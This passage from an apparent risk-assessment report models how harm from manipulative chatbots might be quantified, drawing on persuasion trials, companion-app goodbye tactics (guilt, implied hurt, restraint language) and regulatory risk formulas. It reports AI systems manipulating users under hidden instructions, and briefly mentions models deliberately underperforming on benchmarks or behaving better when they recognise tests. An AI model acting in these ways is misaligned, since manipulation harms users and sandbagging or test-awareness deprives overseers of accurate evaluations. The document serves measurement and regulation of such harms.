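Giving someone an accurate, relevant fact is rational persuasion, so the number of claims does not measure the amount of manipulation. It comes closer when many of the claims are false or arrive too fast for anyone to check. Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with championship debaters and other human persuaders. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

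They also give a better idea of the curve's shape. In one condition, the researchers limited the chatbot to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Its average reply fell from 294 words to 55, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, a loss of 25 claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points. The models and issues differed from those in the earlier study, but we would expect this smaller loss if each additional claim adds less than the one before.

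A curve based on the logarithm of the number of claims fits this pattern. It explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. On such a curve, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 5 claims to 10 would add as much as going from 20 to 40. A fall from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so the 4.2 points correspond to about 2.6 points per doubling.

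The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but it is still an imperfect measure. After practising against the chatbot, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase to between four and five. They were then just as persuasive as the slowed-down chatbot, which made about 12. A debater's claim therefore seems to have been more persuasive, on average, than one of the chatbot's.

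The unit also depends on which outcome is measured. In the petition experiments, the prompt telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the effects on attitudes and on signing were almost uncorrelated (0.05). Toxicologists face the same situation when a substance damages the liver and the nerves at different doses, so they draw a separate dose-response curve for each effect.

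### How doses add up over time

If the effect of one conversation lasts until the next, repeated exposure can build up. Toxicologists describe a similar build-up in the body with a half-life, the time it takes for half of a substance to disappear, but persuasion doesn't seem to have a constant half-life. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, more than half of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. If 40% of the effect carried over from each month to the next, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. But in the debater study's follow-up after five to ten months, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The studies used different models and issues, but the gap between 0.01% and 14% is large enough to suggest that most of the effect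 fades quickly and a small part lasts.

Evidence on repeated exposure is mixed. In their eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to follow its hidden instruction. People in the top third of predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those in the bottom third, but their attitudes did not shift more. Weekly surveys also showed no build-up of the effect over time.

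One possible explanation is that each small effect had faded before the next arrived. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, 0.059 among those with an opening within seven days, and 0.034 among everyone. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also covers only opinions. Attachment grew with repeated contact in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so an assessor should not assume that opinion change and attachment accumulate in the same way.

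### Four curves through one test result

None of these experiments varied the amount of manipulation while holding everything else constant, so the relationship between amount and effect is unknown. An invented example shows how much the predicted effect depends on that relationship. Suppose a test with ten tactics per conversation raises the share of people who change their minds by 10 percentage points over a baseline conversation. The table shows four curves that fit this result, where *d* is the number of tactics per conversation. The last three columns give the increase over the baseline in percentage points.

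| Curve | Formula | 1 tactic | 4 tactics | 10 tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *d* | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Threshold at 3 | 0 up to 3, then 10(*d* − 3) / 7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| Saturating | 12*d* / (2 + *d*) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Inverted U | 12.18 × *d* × e^(−*d*/4) | 9.5 | 17.9 | 10.0 |

If a million people each encountered one tactic in everyday use, it could change between zero and about 95,000 additional minds. An assessor who scaled down the effect of the heavy test dose in proportion to the number of tactics would predict 10,000. That would be too high if an occasional tactic has little effect on people, and too low if the first tactic has most of the effect or if heavy doses make people less receptive.

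The basic income experiment shows how hard this is to settle with real data. The hidden instruction produced about a quarter as many words on the policy per conversation as the open conversation did. If the effect were proportional to the number of words, one such mention would have about a quarter of the effect, or 0.09 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 on people who heard the argument because of the instruction, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.136. That interval includes both the proportional prediction and the almost complete lack of effect that a threshold would imply. Many of these people had also heard the argument more than once, so a proportional relationship would predict an effect larger than 0.09 for them.

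Of the four shapes, the saturating curve has the best support for political claims, and the inverted U has the best support for the appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot. A manipulative chatbot could produce an inverted U if people noticed the pressure and resisted it, but pressure can still work on people who notice it. Participants in the open conversation about basic income rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more intent on persuading them than a chatbot on a neutral topic, and it still changed many of their minds.

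An inverted U would be the most misleading shape for a safety test. Suppose model A uses 4 tactics per conversation, model B uses 10, and the last curve in the table applies to both. In a trial, A raises the share of people who change their minds by 17.9 percentage points over the baseline and B by only 10, so B looks safer even though it manipulates two and a half times as often. If everyday conversations are a quarter as long, users encounter 1 tactic from A and 2.5 from B. A's effect then falls to 9.5 points and B's rises to 16.3, which reverses the ranking even though neither model has changed.

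The same curve could also make the tactic rate look irrelevant. Doses of 2 and 7 tactics are on opposite sides of the peak, and each produces an effect of 14.8 points, so an experiment that compared only those two doses would find no difference despite a 3.5-fold increase in tactics. This could explain the small gap that Akbulut and colleagues found between their two steering conditions, but both conditions could instead have been on the flat part of a saturating curve, and two doses are too few to distinguish these explanations.

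An average dose is not enough either, unless the curve is a straight line. Suppose half of users encounter 8 tactics and the rest none, instead of everyone encountering 4. The average dose is the same, but on the saturating curve the average effect falls from 8 points to 4.8, because the second four tactics add less than the first four. On the threshold curve, it rises from 1.4 points to 3.6, because more people go well past the threshold. Two chatbots with the same tactic rate and the same number of users could therefore do different amounts of harm if one spreads its tactics less evenly across users.

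## Formulas for combining efficacy, tactic rate and reach

The most obvious way to estimate harm is to multiply the measurements together:

expected harm = people reached × tactic rate × efficacy × severity

In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, for example, non-explicit steering produced a tactic rate of 8.8% and an excess of 14.2 percentage points in belief flips. Suppose such a system talks to a million people who start out opposed, and each changed mind counts as one unit of harm. The formula gives 1,000,000 × 0.088 × 0.142 × 1, or about 12,500 units.

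Multiplying efficacy, tactic rate and reach treats risk as an average, as *CENTRY* (2026) does when it defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the frequency of events that could start a harmful sequence, the probability that the whole sequence occurs, and the size of the resulting harm. They intend the method to cover harmful manipulation but have tested it mostly on cyber attacks, where the factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

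Murray and colleagues also cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. Each probability after the first is conditional on the one before. The simple product for manipulation has no such conditions, so it is correct only if all of these assumptions hold:

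- The tactic rate is a share of people. Published rates are often shares of responses, which can't be converted without the original logs.
- Efficacy is the effect of encountering a tactic, compared with the same conversation without it.
- People who encounter tactics are neither easier nor harder to influence than everyone else.
- The number of tactics per person is the same in the test as in everyday use, or makes no difference.
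- The test also matches everyday use in its users, topics and instructions.
- Every change that the efficacy figure counts is harmful, and the severity figure is the average for the people who change.
- An attempt that fails does no harm.

### Counting the tactics twice

The published efficacy figures can't be multiplied by the tactic rate, because they already include the effects of both the tactics and the honest arguments in each conversation. Doing so gives 0.303 × 17.6 = 5.3 percentage points for explicit steering and 0.088 × 14.2 = 1.2 for non-explicit steering. This makes explicit steering look 4.3 times as risky, although the measured excess in flips was only 1.24 times as large. It also understates the number of flips. For non-explicit steering among a million opposed users, the product implies 12,500 more flips than the cards would produce, while the measured result implies 142,000.

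The problem extends beyond this study. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A success rate therefore reflects both propensity and capability, and multiplying that rate by a measure of propensity counts propensity twice.

A smaller trial shows the same pattern with outcomes closer to harm. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked to a neutral assistant, an agent with a hidden manipulative aim, or an agent with such an aim and a set of established psychological strategies. In the emotional problems, 12.8% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the neutral assistant,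 42.3% with the hidden aim alone and 41.5% with the added strategies. In the financial problems, about 60% shifted with either manipulative agent, compared with 28% or 36% with the neutral assistant (the paper gives both figures). If the agent with strategies used more tactics, multiplying efficacy by tactic rate would make it look more dangerous than the other manipulative agent, even though its effect was no larger.

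The measured excess already estimates the system's total influence, so an assessor who wants that figure doesn't need a tactic rate. To estimate only what manipulation adds, the assessor has to subtract the effect of the rest of the conversation.

The two steering conditions allow a rough attempt at this subtraction. Assume that the excess consists of a fixed contribution *h* from everything except the tactics, plus a contribution *k* multiplied by the tactic rate:

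14.2 = *h* + 0.088*k*

17.6 = *h* + 0.303*k*

Solving the equations gives *k* = 15.8 and *h* = 12.8. Tactics would then account for 1.4 of the 14.2 points under non-explicit steering and 4.8 of the 17.6 points under explicit steering. These figures are close to the simple products of 1.2 and 5.3, but only because *k* happens to be close to the measured excesses. The 95% confidence interval for *k* runs from about −12 to +44, so the tactics could have reduced the model's influence or been nearly three times as effective as estimated. The calculation also assumes that the two conditions differed only in how often the model used tactics, but the instructions for non-explicit steering included not deceiving anyone.

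### A sum over groups, contexts and tactics

A better formula starts with one kind of user in one kind of conversation. Let *q* be the probability that such a user encounters a particular tactic. Among the people who encounter it, let *y*₁ be the probability of a bad outcome, and let *y*₀ be what that probability would have been if the model had made the same case without the tactic. If *z* is the probability of a bad outcome for everyone else, the overall share of bad outcomes is:

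*q* × *y*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *z*

Without the tactic, it would be:

*q* × *y*₀ + (1 − *q*) × *z*

The people who never encounter the tactic cancel out, which leaves a difference of *q* × (*y*₁ − *y*₀). Multiplying this by the number of people *n* and the severity *s* gives the harm from one tactic in one group and context. The total is the sum over all groups, contexts and tactics:

expected outcome harm = Σ *n* × *q* × (*y*₁ − *y*₀) × *s*

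Each term can take a different value in each row of the sum. A conversation that contains both guilt and false urgency needs its own row, because counting it once under each tactic would wrongly add their effects.

De Freitas and colleagues measured most of these terms in one narrow context, when someone says goodbye to an AI companion. They audited apps to measure how often each tactic appears, and ran a randomised experiment to measure how much longer people stay after encountering it than after a plain goodbye.

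| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies | Extra time per person | Share of all extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 27 seconds | 22% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | 21.1% | 26 seconds | 13% |
| Pressing the user to answer | 19.8% | 39 seconds | 19% |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | 15.5% | 82 seconds | 31% |
| Language of physical restraint | 13.4% | 47 seconds | 15% |
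| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Unknown |

The tactics' shares of replies add up to 107%, apparently because some replies contained more than one tactic. A manipulative reply adds about 40 seconds on average, weighting each tactic by its frequency. If 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations include a goodbye and 37.4% of the replies are manipulative, the tactics add between 480 and 960 hours of chat per million conversations. Hints that the user will miss something appear in less than a sixth of manipulative replies but produce almost a third of the extra time, so a developer who removed only the most common tactic would leave most of the effect in place.

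This estimate is in hours because no one has measured how much harm an extra minute of unwanted chat does. It also combines data from different populations. The goodbye rates come from two other chatbots and a study of loneliness, the tactic rates from five companion apps, and the effects from paid participants who chatted with a custom-built companion.

### What the missing terms would take to measure

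Companies could estimate *n* and *q* from their own logs if they group conversations by user and test the judge on the topics people discuss. The effect of each tactic, *y*₁ − *y*₀, is harder to measure because it requires comparing each manipulative message with the same message without the manipulation.

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks with AI responses that had roughly the same meaning but different framing. On a vulnerability index from 0 to 1, neutral responses scored 0.22, appeals to moral or communal benefit 0.46, claims of majority support 0.49, emotional urgency 0.53 and appeals to authority 0.58. The index also rose with the intensity of each framing. But it combines compliance, trust and emotional reaction, so the 0.36 difference between neutral responses and appeals to authority does not mean that 36% more people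 did something harmful, and an assessor can't multiply it by a number of users. The paper gives the correlation between intensity and vulnerability as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, which is a reason to treat the results as preliminary.

A company could measure the effect in ordinary use with a different experiment. Whenever its chatbot drafted a manipulative reply, the system would randomly send either the draft or a rewrite that made the same case without the tactic. Because only these replies would be randomised, the result would apply to the people who encounter the tactics. Users would encounter less manipulation than before, but the company would still knowingly send some manipulative replies.

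Such an experiment would need about 3,400 initially opposed people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point difference in belief flips, the gap between the two steering conditions. The policy experiments had just over 500.

Severity has the least evidence. The trial by Sabour and colleagues labelled some options as harmful in advance, so it measured whether people chose badly but not how much a bad choice would harm them. To measure that, researchers would have to follow people exposed to the tactics for months, record outcomes such as lost savings or broken relationships, and again compare these with the outcomes of similar people who were not exposed.

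### When tactics concentrate on susceptible people

Even accurate averages can give the wrong answer when the people who encounter the most tactics are also the easiest to influence. Suppose that 98% of users have a 1% chance of encountering a tactic, which harms 2% of those who encounter it. The other 2% of users have a 50% chance of encountering it, and it harms 40% of them. The average tactic rate is 1.98% and the average effect is 2.76%. Multiplying the two gives 0.055%, or about 550 people harmed per million users. Calculating each group separately gives a different result:

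0.98 × 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0042

The true figure is 0.42%, or about 4,200 people per million, nearly eight times as many. About 4,000 of them are in the susceptible 2%.

The difference between the two results is the covariance of the tactic rate and the effect:

average of (rate × effect) = average rate × average effect + covariance

The covariance is positive when the system manipulates susceptible people more often, which can happen if it learns from users' reactions. The covariance can also be negative. If the susceptible 2% had a 1% chance of encountering a tactic and everyone else had a 2% chance, the average rate would still be 1.98%, but the number of people harmed would fall to about 470 per million.

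A trial may miss the susceptible group. For ethical reasons, Sabour and colleagues screened out people whose physical or mental health conditions made them vulnerable to distress. If a trial excluded the susceptible 2% in the example, it would find an effect of 2%, and the product would fall to 0.04%. Even among the people who passed the screening, those with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more showed weaker signs of the same pattern. The trial had only 233 participants, so its results can suggest which groups an assessor should study separately, but they do not supply reliable values for the formula.

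Analysts of terrorism have had the same problem with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that this formula works well for floods, where engineers can estimate how often a river reaches a given flow, how likely a levee is to fail at that flow, and how much damage would follow. The committee judged the formula inadequate for terrorism because its terms are seldom independent. For example, an attacker may choose a target because it is vulnerable.

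Cox (2008) criticises the same formula for ignoring correlations and for producing risks that are not additive. Both faults appear in the chatbot example, where the product for the susceptible group alone is 4,000 cases per million users, but the product of the averages for the whole population is 550.

According to the National Research Council committee, conditional probabilities can in principle handle dependence between the terms, but they can't easily represent feedback, in which a decision about one term changes the others. Feedback can occur even with floods, because better protection encourages people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a flood gets through. The sum over groups and tactics has the same weakness. If a developer trained a model to stop using guilt and it started using false urgency instead, deleting the rows for guilt would overstate the benefit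 of the training.

### Harm from attempts that fail

The sum so far covers only outcome harm. If a tactic never works, *y*₁ − *y*₀ is zero, and so is the estimated harm, however many people the system tries to manipulate. Some tactics may even backfire, as appeals to guilt and fear may have done in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. If moving in the model's direction is harmful, a tactic that backfires makes the estimated harm negative, so the manipulation is counted as protecting people.

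On the view that manipulation always wrongs the person it targets, process harm needs a term of its own:

expected total harm = Σ *n* × *q* × [(*y*₁ − *y*₀) × *s* + *w*]

The weight *w* is the harm of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Apart from this weight, the process term depends only on the number of attempts. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) shows how evaluators might collect such counts. It defines eight AI behaviours linked to psychological harm and detectable in a single response, such as claiming to have emotions or asking users to stay because the AI needs them. Not all eight are necessarily manipulative, but evaluators can count them without waiting to learn whether anyone was harmed.

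One objection to the formula is that it adds quantities in different units. Outcome harm might be measured in lost money or cases of illness, while process harm is measured in attempts, and no experiment can establish how many attempts are as bad as one case. The choice of *w*, the weight on each attempt, can determine which system looks worse. Suppose system A makes 100,000 attempts and harms 100 people, while system B makes 10,000 attempts and harms 400. If each harmed person counts as 1 and each attempt counts as *w*, system A scores worse only when *w* is above 1/300.

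Fixed weights can hide this choice. The benchmark *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), for example, calculates an overall harm score with weights of 0.4 for the intensity of manipulation, 0.3 for the impact on the worst-affected group and 0.3 for risk over time. Different weights could change how systems rank. Reporting process harm and outcome harm separately leaves the trade-off to the people who use the estimate.

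Outcome harms, such as a lost friendship and lost savings, also have no natural common unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes two ways to deal with this. One is to put a price on intangible harm, as courts sometimes do. For example, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The other is to rank harms by severity without pricing them.

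Ranks are often easier to agree on, but multiplying them is risky because they show which harm is worse, not by how much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability to get a risk score between 1 and 64. A score of 64 does not necessarily mean twice as much risk as 32. The review also found it unclear how the developer scores each component.

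### Expected harm, severity first or probability first

The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues compare several methods. One is expected harm, the sum of probability times severity over all possible events. Under this method, a catastrophe can count as a minimal risk if it is unlikely enough. A severity-first rule avoids this by setting a minimum severity and estimating probabilities only for systems that reach it. A probability-first rule starts with a minimum probability instead.

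The following invented systems show how much the results can differ. Severity is in arbitrary units.

| System | Probability per user per year | Severity of one case | Expected harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: talks users into small, useless purchases | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B: talks users into a ruinous investment | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| C: drives users to serious self-harm | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |

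A regulator who examined every system with an expected harm above 0.3 would choose A and B and miss C. A severity-first rule with a minimum of 1,000 would select B and C, and a probability-first rule with a minimum of 1 in 100 would select only A. The order would not matter if the regulator applied both minimums to every system, but the purpose of applying one first is to avoid studying the systems that fail it.

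Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. For example, it bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, because the intrusion is severe, regardless of how likely harm is. The Act bans manipulative systems only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and Gasiola and colleagues read this condition as a second test, applied after severity is assessed. They also argue that expected harm is not enough on its own because the Act weighs it against a system's purpose and the costs of regulation. For instance, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

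For manipulative AI, a severity-first rule helps direct scarce testing towards conversations about suicide, life savings or medical treatment. But it can miss small harms to very large numbers of people. With 100 million users, system A would cause 10 million useless purchases a year, and its total expected harm would be five times that of system C.

The regulator does not have to choose one rule before collecting the data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes Kaplan and Garrick's (1981) approach, which characterises risk by what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. The rows of the conditional sum contain the same information before an assessor adds them up. An assessor who keeps the rows can apply any of the three rules later, whereas the total alone would not show whether the harm comes from millions of small losses or a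 few disasters.

### Risk per conversation or per year

The probability of harm also depends on which event is being counted. Suppose a chatbot causes a harmful decision in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and each of its ten million users has 300 conversations a year. The risk is 0.001% per conversation but about 0.3% per user per year, and the expected number of harmful decisions is 30,000 a year. If a regulator set a limit of 1 in 10,000 without saying whether it applied per conversation or per user per year, the chatbot would meet the first limit but exceed the second.

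Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the possibility that companies will choose whichever interpretation suits them. The AI Act gives companies an opportunity to do this because it relies on them to do many of the assessments themselves. If a system falls within one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, its provider can still exempt it by judging that it poses no significant risk. A provider could also benefit from collecting little data, because if it treats an event it has never observed as having zero probability, the estimated risk is also zero.

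A company could also make its chatbot's manipulative efficacy look smaller by comparing the chatbot with highly persuasive reading material, or by leaving vulnerable people out of its trials. It could report an average tactic rate that hides a small group of heavily manipulated users. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. For a chatbot, this could mean reporting the risk both per conversation and per user per year. A regulator could also require separate figures for each user group and a description of the baseline, which would make it easier to detect a misleading average, an excluded group or an unusually persuasive baseline.

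## Carrying uncertainty through to the final estimate

A formula for expected harm gives a single number, such as 4,200 people harmed per million users, even when its inputs are little better than guesses. The number alone doesn't show how wrong it could be. A regulator could act on an estimate that might be off by 10%, but might do better to collect more data first if it could be off by a factor of 50, since the true figure might then be 84 or 210,000. The number alone can't support a ranking either, because a system with an estimate of 4,200 may well be safer than one with an estimate of 3,000 if both are uncertain by a factor of five. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that single scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

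### Chance, ignorance and doubt about the model

If a chatbot causes a harmful decision in exactly one in a million conversations, ten million conversations will produce 10 such decisions on average. Chance alone would usually put the actual number anywhere from 4 to 17, and no amount of research would narrow that range. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. If one in a million is only a best guess, and the true rate could be three times higher or lower, the average itself could be anywhere from about 3 to 30. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true rate, and more testing would reduce it.

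Collecting more data also doesn't remove the differences between people. In a replication of the experiment in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 115 people talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points in one direction or the other, with a standard deviation of 21.0. Researchers can estimate the average to within about 4 points from these figures, but they can't predict with much precision how far a particular user would move.

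Uncertainty about which dose-response model is right is harder to express as a range. The four curves in the earlier example all fitted the same test result, but their predictions ranged from zero to 95,000 changed minds. Measuring that result more precisely would not show which curve was right. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, recommend fitting several models and either pooling or averaging their results. Averaging the four curves with equal weights would give about 36,000 changed minds, but the spread between their predictions is more informative than the average.

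Averaging also covers only the models someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that advanced AI involves both uncertainty in which we can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities, and "radical uncertainty", in which we can't even list the events.

### A method built for cyber attacks

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, observes that the people who build risk scenarios often work separately from those who estimate probabilities. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI combine the two tasks in a six-step method, which they tested on cyber attacks.

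They first choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are plausible, have happened often and would change if attackers had AI. In the second step, they split each scenario into the factors from the previous section (attackers, attempts, success and damage), and split success further into the stages of an attack. Smaller pieces are easier to estimate, but splitting a stage too finely can leave out routes that an expert would have considered when judging the stage as a whole.

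The third step is to estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk if attackers did not use AI. The researchers base this estimate on past incidents and statistics, and an outside expert reviews the figures. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of twelve probabilities, for example by cutting the chance that attackers collect a victim's files from 90% to 25%. The expert objected to all three. This is weak evidence that the review works, because the researchers had warned the expert that some values might be false, and two of the objections were only that the figures seemed a little high.

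In the fourth step, the researchers choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI model that relate to the factors in the scenario. They use benchmarks because these are cheap and apply to many models. The fifth step connects benchmark results to risk. Experts consider a hypothetical AI that can reliably solve a given benchmark task but none harder, and estimate how likely an attacker with access to it would be to succeed at each stage. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.

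For every estimate, the experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. They answer alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers, without having to agree. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, therefore used human experts for only one scenario and language models to simulate experts for the rest. In validation tests, the simulated experts' reasoning and trends closely matched those of one group of human experts but not a second group's.

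The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value for each factor from a distribution fitted to an expert's answers, calculates the risk from those values, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution that an assessor can use to find, for example, the level of harm that only 5% of draws exceed. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, so the distribution also reflects how much the experts disagree.

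For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attempts, the researchers use a distribution with this mean:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Here *a* and *b* are the lower and upper limits and *m* is the most likely value. With limits of 2 and 20 attempts a year and a most likely value of 5, the mean is 7. An assessor who multiplied only the most likely values would underestimate the expected harm.

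The simulation accounts for uncertainty about the factors' values but not for chance variation in how much harm occurs each year. Each draw gives an expected annual harm, so a result of $100 million could mean a loss of $100 million every year or a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $1 billion. A second simulation inside the first could add this variation, but Murray and colleagues leave it out for simplicity. They acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few disasters cause most of the harm, and advise modelling such disasters separately.

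The method also gives zero probability to any route to harm that nobody listed, and it leaves out the possibility that more attackers will try if their chance of success rises. Benchmarks may understate what a model can do, because the testers made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possible understatement would matter more than any other uncertainty in their calculations.

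### Adapting the method to manipulation

Murray and colleagues think their method should also work for harmful manipulation because such manipulation has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. A scammer who uses a chatbot to deceive people fits this description. The numbers of scammers and attempts, the share of targets who pay and the money lost would replace the factors for a cyber attack. A chatbot that manipulates its own users without instructions fits less clearly. The researchers do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, and a gradual shift in the opinions of millions of people may be such a risk.

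For unprompted manipulation, the number of relevant conversations and the tactic rate would replace the number of attackers and attempts. A risk difference would replace the probability of success, and a control group would replace past incidents as the baseline.

The indicators would be the hardest part to adapt. Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks scored by another AI system, because results are no longer comparable if the judge changes. That rule would exclude most of the published tactic rates. Their method also requires tasks ranked by difficulty, so that success at a hard task implies success at the easier ones. Persuasion may have no such order. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chatbot's effect on attitudes was almost unrelated to its effect on whether people signed the petition.

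Researchers can measure persuasion directly in randomised trials, so they would need expert judgement mainly to extrapolate from those trials to everyday use. Such judgements may vary a lot. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, FAR.AI, September 2026) factors persuasion risk into contact, attempt and success, and the eight experts surveyed for it disagreed widely on the inputs.

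### Bands in place of precise probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the methods engineers use for nuclear power plants and spacecraft. Engineers trace the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the known failure rates of the parts. The researchers argue that this approach does not carry over directly to AI, because a neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates and its behaviour can change with each new release.

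In one approach, assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the resources it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

Compared with the SaferAI method, this covers more kinds of harm and requires less precision when evidence is thin. But Murray and colleagues think the choice of scenarios could be overwhelming. Bands also discard information. If they ran from 1% to 10% and from 10% to 100%, an effect of 11% would share a band with 90% but not with 9%. The loss grows when an assessor combines several bands. Three probabilities that each lie between 1% and 10% have a product between one in a million and one in a thousand. With distributions, the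 combined range can be much narrower, because the probabilities are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

### Combining three uncertain factors

In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot, 3% of them encounter a manipulative tactic, the tactic changes the decisions of 3% of those people, and 10% of the changed decisions are harmful. Multiplying these figures gives 90 people harmed. Each percentage is uncertain by a factor of three either way, with 95% confidence, and the errors are independent.

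If all three percentages were three times too low, the true number would be 27 times higher, or 2,430. If all three were three times too high, it would be about 3. These are the stacked worst cases. To find a realistic range, assume that the logarithm of each factor is normally distributed. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and for independent errors the squares of the spreads add up:

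combined factor = e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) = e^1.90 ≈ 6.7

The 95% range is therefore a factor of 6.7 either way, or about 13 to 600 people. The chance that the true number exceeds 2,430 is about 1 in 2,900.

If the best guesses are medians, their product, 90, is the median of the result. The distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher, at about 144. Expected harm is a mean, so multiplying the best guesses would understate it by more than a third.

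The uncertainty factor of 6.7 either way assumes that the errors are independent. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor rises to about 15, and with perfect correlation it reaches 27. Errors can be correlated when inputs share a flaw. For example, if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the tests will underestimate both its tactic rate and its efficacy.

An assessor who knows nothing about the correlation between the factors can still put an upper limit on the chance of a high total. Each of the three factors has a 2.5% chance of being more than three times its best guess, so the chance that at least one of them is that high is at most 7.5%. The total can exceed 2,430 only if at least one factor is that high, so the chance of more than 2,430 people being harmed is also at most 7.5%.

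The European Food Safety Authority used this kind of reasoning, called probability bounds analysis, in *Risks for animal and human health*, its assessment of polychlorinated naphthalenes, a group of industrial chemicals. It repeated the calculation for every combination of judgements from three exposure experts and three toxicologists, which also showed how much the experts' disagreements affected the results.

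The most uncertain factor tends to account for most of the uncertainty in the final estimate. If two factors are uncertain by a factor of 2 and the third by a factor of 10, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. Knowing the first two exactly would reduce that only to 10, so further research should concentrate on the third.

### Whether toxicology's stacked factors are too cautious

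When toxicologists divide an animal dose by several factors of ten, they appear to be stacking worst cases, and critics say the resulting limits are too strict. The estimates in Gaylor and Kodell (2000), *Percentiles of the Product of Uncertainty Factors for Establishing Probabilistic Reference Doses*, support this criticism only for three or four factors. Gaylor and Kodell treated the factors as quantities that vary from chemical to chemical and estimated how large their product must be to protect people in about 95% of cases. They suggest 33 for one factor, 100 for two, 300 for three and 900 for four, whereas multiplying tens gives 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. By this standard, two tens are about right and a single ten is too small.

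Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, reply that the tenfold factors were never meant as worst cases. Two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the combined factor of 100 and chose it arbitrarily. Martin and colleagues calculate from drug data that the factor needed to extrapolate from rats to humans exceeds 100 for 15% to 20% of chemicals. In other analyses of rodent data, the share ranges from less than 5% to nearly 40%, depending on the distributions chosen. Most of the human data also come from healthy adults, so they may understate how much people differ.

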